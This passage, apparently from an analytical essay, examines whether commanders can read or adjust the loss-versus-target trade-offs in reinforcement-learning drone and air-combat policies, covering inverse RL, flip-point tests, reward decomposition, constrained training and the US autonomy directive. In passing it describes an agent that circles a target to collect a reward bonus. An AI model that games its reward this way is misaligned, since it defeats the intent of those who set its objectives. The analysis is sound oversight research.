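Later work shows when behaviour reveals more. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from 2021, studied agents trained with an entropy bonus, which choose better actions more often but not always. The exact probabilities then carry information about how much better one action is. For a drone of this kind,

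ln(probability of A / probability of B) = (value of A − value of B) / τ

where τ, the temperature, sets how random the policy is. With τ = 1, a drone that attacks A 88% of the time values A about 2 points above B, which implies a price of 6. If τ is really 2, the same 88% implies a price of about 1. An analyst therefore needs to know the temperature, and many developers remove the randomness before deployment by having the policy always take its most probable action. Even with ideal data from one environment, the method recovers the reward only up to potential-based shaping.

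All these results assume a competent agent. *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) drops that assumption. It shows that the same behaviour fits both an agent that pursues a goal well and an agent that has the opposite goal but always chooses the worst action for it, and that a preference for simple explanations does not distinguish the two. RAND's circling aircraft are a mild case of this problem, because their flight path fits both a heavy penalty for losses and a failure to learn.

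Two rewards can lead to the same behaviour in every situation that testers have covered but different behaviour in others. For example, with a penalty of either 6 or 10 for being lost, a drone attacks A when A carries a 50% risk of loss. If the risk rises to 70% and the drone can detect the change, it still attacks A with a penalty of 6 but switches to B with a penalty of 10. A commander who has seen only the first situation can't predict what the drone will do in the second.

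### Win rates mix good trades with bad ones

A win rate or a ratio of kills to losses does not show a commander the worst trade a policy will accept, because it averages over all the trades the policy made. The average also depends on which fights the testers chose.

Suppose a duel always destroys one of the two aircraft. A bold policy that treats a loss as equal to one kill attacks whenever its chance of success is above 50%. A cautious policy that treats a loss as equal to two kills requires 67%. In test fights with success rates of 90%, 70% and 55%, the bold policy attacks in all three, while the cautious policy declines the last.

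| Policy | Kills per loss, equal mix of fights | Kills per loss, eight in ten fights easy |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Cautious | 4.0 | 7.2 |

In the second mix, 80% of the fights offer a 90% chance of success and the other two kinds make up 10% each. A developer who tested the bold policy on this mix could report 5.5 kills per loss, better than the cautious policy's 4.0 in the harder test. If every fight were easy, both policies would score 9 kills per loss.

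Developers could make many of these trade-offs visible by reporting results separately for each kind of fight, including the fights their agents declined. Reinforcement learning does not require them to publish a single average, so this is a criticism of how researchers report their results.

### A new priority means new training and new tests

With most air-combat policies, as with RAND's planner, changing a weight in the reward means retraining the policy and checking that it has not lost some other ability. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires the US services to test changes made to a weapon after its initial operational testing. An autonomous weapon that needed approval from senior officials needs it again if its new algorithms fall outside what they approved.

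Retraining is a practical obstacle, but developers can shorten the wait by starting from the existing policy instead of an untrained network. If the staff knows before the campaign which priorities it may want, developers can avoid the wait by preparing several policies in advance.

### The case for testing instead of reading

Defenders of learned policies can accept most of this and still reject the conclusion, because explicit weights also have effects that their users don't foresee. The hand-written rule in Palmas's swarm-defence study, as printed, put the least valuable zone first. Anyone could read the rule, yet it still went into a published comparison. A commander who has seen a policy's results in 10,000 simulated attacks, but never its weights, may understand it better than one who has read a formula and run no simulations.

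This is the strongest reply to the argument, and it shows that someone can read a formula without understanding it. It gives less support to the claim that a learned policy is as good as a formula. Engineers can test a planner in thousands of runs too, and they can also find its mistake by working through one example on paper, correct one term and know what else the correction affects.

Even if a policy never hits a friendly aircraft in 10,000 simulated fights, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the 95% confidence level. More importantly, the figure applies only to enemies like the simulated ones. Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, point out that game-playing programs succeed by exploiting regularities, which nature and the adversary break in military tasks. The RAND team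 recommends measuring robustness and explainability as well as how close a system comes to the best possible score.

Testing is most convincing when people can judge the results. In another RAND study, *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems*, Bunch, Hou and colleagues (2024) considered reinforcement learning for decisions at the level of a whole military operation. They expect such systems to be limited to processes that humans already perform, because the systems are black boxes and people are reluctant to trust unintuitive decisions. People cannot reasonably evaluate the output of much larger processes. Bunch and colleagues also found that the training gets harder to define precisely as the application grows. The literature offered solutions to many individual problems, but none that covered all the problems a broad application would probably have. They suggest starting with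 narrow applications, which may carry less risk.

A commander can't read the trade-offs directly from a trained policy, but the staff can often measure them if the task is narrow enough and the simulator is good enough.

### Finding the point where the choice flips

The most direct measurement is to change one feature of a scenario until the policy changes its decision. For the two-target drone, testers could keep everything else fixed and raise the risk of loss at target A. If c is the price of a drone and q is the risk at A, attacking A is better as long as

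4.4 > c × (q − 0.1)

A drone that abandons A when the risk passes 83% has an implied penalty of 6, while one that switches at 47% has a penalty of 12. A single scenario could show only that the penalty was below 11, but the risk at which the drone switches determines its value. If testers know only that the switch is between 80% and 85%, the penalty is between 5.9 and 6.3. They can locate the switch to within one percentage point in seven trials by halving the interval each time.

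Amin and Singh gave theoretical support for this approach in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They showed that an experimenter who can choose the environments in which an agent acts can rule out many rewards that would fit its behaviour in a single environment. Some ambiguity always remains, such as the overall scale of the reward.

The number from such a test combines the weight the designer set with the effects of discounting, the training opponents and any mistakes in how the policy judges danger. It is more useful to a commander than the number in the reward function because it describes the trade the aircraft will actually make, but it holds only near the tested scenario. Lockheed's agent weighed hits given and taken about equally at 2,000 feet and very differently at 800, so its testers would have needed a separate flip point for each range.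 Tests far outside the training scenarios can also produce arbitrary behaviour that reflects no trade-off.

The method requires only a simulator and a way to estimate the true risks, such as replaying each scenario many times, so it works without access to the network. Yet the main air-combat studies, including Lockheed's and the Swiss group's, report wins and losses but not flip points.

### Splitting a policy's expected return into its parts

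Reward decomposition exposes the trade-off from inside the training process. Many algorithms learn a function Q(s, a), the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) describes a network with a separate output for each part of the reward, so that

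Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

The agent still chooses the action with the highest total. Researchers first used the separate outputs to speed up learning. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues turned them into explanations in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, from 2019, by comparing two actions part by part. For the two-target drone with a loss penalty of 6, the comparison is:

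| Part of the reward | Attack A | Attack B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target destroyed | 8.0 | 3.6 | +4.4 |
| Drone lost | −3.0 | −0.6 | −2.4 |
| Total | 5.0 | 3.0 | +2.0 |

The total shows only that the drone prefers A, while the parts show that it accepts 2.4 points more expected loss to gain 4.4 points of target value. If the staff also know that the reward deducted 6 points for each drone lost, they can calculate that the preference flips at a deduction of 11 points per drone.

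Real rewards have many parts, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also defined a short form of the explanation. It keeps only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. If an attack's advantages are worth 5, 1 and 0.5 points and its disadvantages add up to 3, the short form includes only the 5-point advantage.

The parts also give a commander rough control over the agent's choices. Doubling the drone's price doubles the second row, which gives B the better total. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2017) used this idea. If the estimates are accurate, choosing actions by the reweighted totals does at least as well under the new priorities as the old policy did. It may still do much worse than a policy trained on those priorities, because the estimates assume that the agent returns to its old policy after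 the first action.

The main concern is accuracy, because the parts are a network's predictions and can be as misleading about individual actions as some of the critics in Moghaddasi's firefighting simulator. Shaping terms can also fill the chart with points that have no military meaning, such as a large advantage for "good position". PPO normally doesn't estimate the value of each action, so its users would have to train additional networks. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that people need further explanatory steps before they can use such charts to decide what to do.

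### Explanations of air-combat agents

Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues applied reward decomposition to simulated dogfights. *Explainability of AI-Driven Air Combat Agent* (2023) grouped the reward into parts with a tactical meaning and worked through two cases in which experts and non-experts could use the chart to evaluate and debug an agent. Their 2024 follow-up, *Towards Global Explainability of Artificial Intelligence Agent Tactics in Close Air Combat*, moved from single decisions to whole tactical situations, to show what an agent prefers in each. This would be useful for finding a fault like Lockheed's, because a chart of expected hits at different ranges might well have shown the value of a hit disappearing at close range before the contest did.

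*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) places this work among methods that base the explanation only on the reward. These methods do not show which observations led the agent to expect a gain or a loss. Saliency maps address this by highlighting the inputs that most affected a network's output. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) combines saliency maps with reward decomposition and recorded trajectories to track how an agent's attention to different inputs changes over time. If a drone hangs back, the reward chart could show a large expected loss, and the saliency map could show whether that estimate depends on the missile site or on something irrelevant.

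For each action its simulated jet chose, *Fighter Jet Navigation and Combat using Deep Reinforcement Learning with Explainable AI* (2025) calculated the average reward the jet would have earned over 1,000 episodes by doing something else. When the agent chose to shoot, shooting earned more than the alternatives. This is a useful check on whether training worked, since it could expose an agent that ignores better options, but it cannot expose a bad reward. An agent that circled a target to collect a bonus would pass the same test, because circling would earn more than attacking.

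In *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics* (2025), Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues from the Swiss group reviewed explanation methods for teams of agents and adapted several to simulated air combat. They want to connect the agents' tactics with reasoning that people can follow, both for planning and for training military personnel. That would help an officer understand why an aircraft turned away, but working out the level of risk at which it would have stayed would take a further step.

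### Do explanations help people?

The best evidence comes from people without military experience. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) tested how well 124 participants understood an agent that played a simple strategy game. The agent's reward had separate parts, such as damage to enemies and damage to allies. One group saw only the game, one also saw saliency maps, one also saw bars for the parts of the reward, and one saw the game with both. Only the group with both explanations understood the agent significantly better than the group with none. The group with only the bars did not, even though the bars show the trade-off directly.

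*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition* reports more encouraging results on whether people can identify an agent's priorities. Its two user studies compared reward bars with short video summaries of an agent's most decisive moments. The bars were generally more useful for identifying priorities, but when agents' priorities differed only slightly, participants did better if they also saw the videos.

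There appears to be no published experiment in which military operators or officers used such explanations to work out an air-combat policy's trade-offs. The nearest evidence is that Brazilian pilots recognised cooperative tactics in recordings of Dantas and colleagues' agents, and that a former pilot helped Lockheed's team adjust its rewards. This evidence is weaker because recognising a tactic is a different skill from estimating what the policy would give up to use it. A suitable experiment would give officers two policies trained with different loss penalties, with and without explanations, and ask them to predict which fights each policy would accept. Their predictions could be checked in the simulator.

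### Policies that take a price as an input

Designers can give the policy an adjustable weight like the planner's by making the weight one of the policy's inputs. In each training episode, the program draws a loss penalty at random, uses it in the reward and gives it to the network. A two-target drone trained on penalties from 0 to 20 would learn to attack A when the input is below 11 and B when it is above. A commander could then enter 12 before a mission without retraining the policy.

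In *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (2019), Yang, Sun and Narasimhan trained a single network to cover a range of priorities. They tested it on two small navigation tasks, a dialogue system and the video game Super Mario Bros. These tasks are very different from controlling a team of fighters against an enemy that adapts, and a policy that must be good at every setting has more to learn than one trained for a single setting.

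The input's effect also depends on how the policy was trained. A setting of 12 can act like 4.4 if losses come late, so the developer should supply a curve showing the measured losses and kills at each setting. The control is not working if losses do not fall as the setting rises.

A price also can't express every preference. Suppose there are three ways to carry out a mission:

| Plan | Targets destroyed | Aircraft lost |
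|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 6 |
| Middle | 5 | 3 |
| Cautious | 2 | 0 |

If each target counts as 1 point, the bold plan is best when the penalty for losing an aircraft is below 1.33 points, and the cautious plan is best above that. No penalty makes the middle plan best. If a commander willing to lose three aircraft raised the penalty gradually, the policy would jump from six losses to none.

### Training to a stated limit

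Constrained training lets the designer state that limit directly. The algorithm maximises the return J(π) while keeping the expected amount of some harm, C(π), at or below a limit d. A common method trains the policy on

J(π) − λ × (C(π) − d)

and adjusts the penalty λ as it goes, in the same way as the simple controller for the relay drones' collision weight. Nobody has to guess the right penalty in advance.

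Suppose the commander of the two-target drone will accept losing the drone in 30% of missions. Attacking A loses it 50% of the time, and attacking B loses it 10% of the time. The best policy within the limit chooses A or B at random with equal probability, and the penalty settles at 11, where the two attacks are equally good. Constrained training produces a readable exchange rate as a by-product, and developers could report it with the policy.

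In this example, the drone still flies into a 50% risk in half of the missions, because the limit does not apply to each individual mission. If the commander meant that no single mission should carry more than a 30% risk, the designers would have to train the drone for that separately.

An explicit limit would suit friendly fire. Selmonaj and colleagues kept a reward that allowed more friendly kills because the stricter version led to more draws. They could instead have set a limit, such as 5 friendly kills per 1,000 fights, and let training find the penalty. Testers would then need many more than 1,000 fights to check the result, because a policy with a true rate of 8 per 1,000 would show 5 or fewer in a 1,000-fight test about one time in five.

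*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) compared constrained methods on simulated robots that had to reach goals without touching hazards. Methods with an adjustable penalty generally kept close to the limit but performed considerably worse at the task. Constrained policy optimisation, a more elaborate method designed to respect the limit at every update, often exceeded it because of approximation errors. The limit also applies to the average over the training scenarios, so a new enemy or a crowded sky can raise friendly fire above it even if the policy does not change.

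### Keeping the weights outside the network

The remaining option is to use learning only in the parts of the system where no one needs to read the priorities. A network could estimate the chance of success and the chance of loss for each target, and a written formula could combine them with the commander's values. Raising the value placed on a drone from 6 to 12 would then change the assignment at once, as it does in an ordinary planner. Walsh and colleagues also recommend hybrid approaches, because command and control combines too many kinds of problem for one method. Dantas and colleagues' behaviour tree is an air-combat example of this general approach, with a learned policy flying only the engagement.

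The written formula controls only the choice of target. If the flying policy was trained with a penalty of 6, it will keep taking risks that suit a penalty of 6 on the way to any target the formula selects. A more careful approach might cut the risk at A from 50% to 30%, which would make A the better target even at a penalty of 12. The formula could not account for this, because its estimates describe the existing flying policy. Lockheed's selector had the same limitation at close range.

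Researchers can also translate a finished network into a readable form. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama trained a decision tree to imitate a network and proved that the tree never loses at a toy version of Pong. A tree for a drone might contain a rule such as "attack if the missile site is more than 5 km away", which an officer can check and change. But the rule doesn't show the trade-off that led to the 5 km threshold, and a tree large enough to imitate a skilled fighter pilot may be as hard to follow as the network.

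### What US policy asks commanders to understand

The 2023 US directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that engagements be consistent with their intentions. The technology and data must be transparent to, auditable by and explainable by "relevant personnel", and trained operators must find the interface easy to understand. These provisions don't require a commander to know how many drones a policy would trade for a target. If the relevant personnel are the engineers, a weapon could meet the explainability requirement while its commander knew only its win rate. The requirement about intentions is harder to meet when the commander knows so little, because a policy with the wrong exchange rate between drones and targets can destroy the right targets but lose more drones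 than the commander intended.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The Department of War's online list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version in mid-August. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the new text should count software that selects targets and directs force as a weapon system in its own right. That definition would clearly cover a trained policy that assigns targets to a swarm.

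The memorandum also requires military AI to be controllable and steerable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, and steerability as the ability to shape its internal behaviour to pursue a given set of objectives. An operator who can watch a swarm and switch it off has considerable control in this sense. Steerability is closer to the missing risk setting, but its definition does not specify who must be able to steer the system or how quickly, so it could cover both a developer who needs three weeks to retrain a policy and a commander who enters a new risk setting before take-off.
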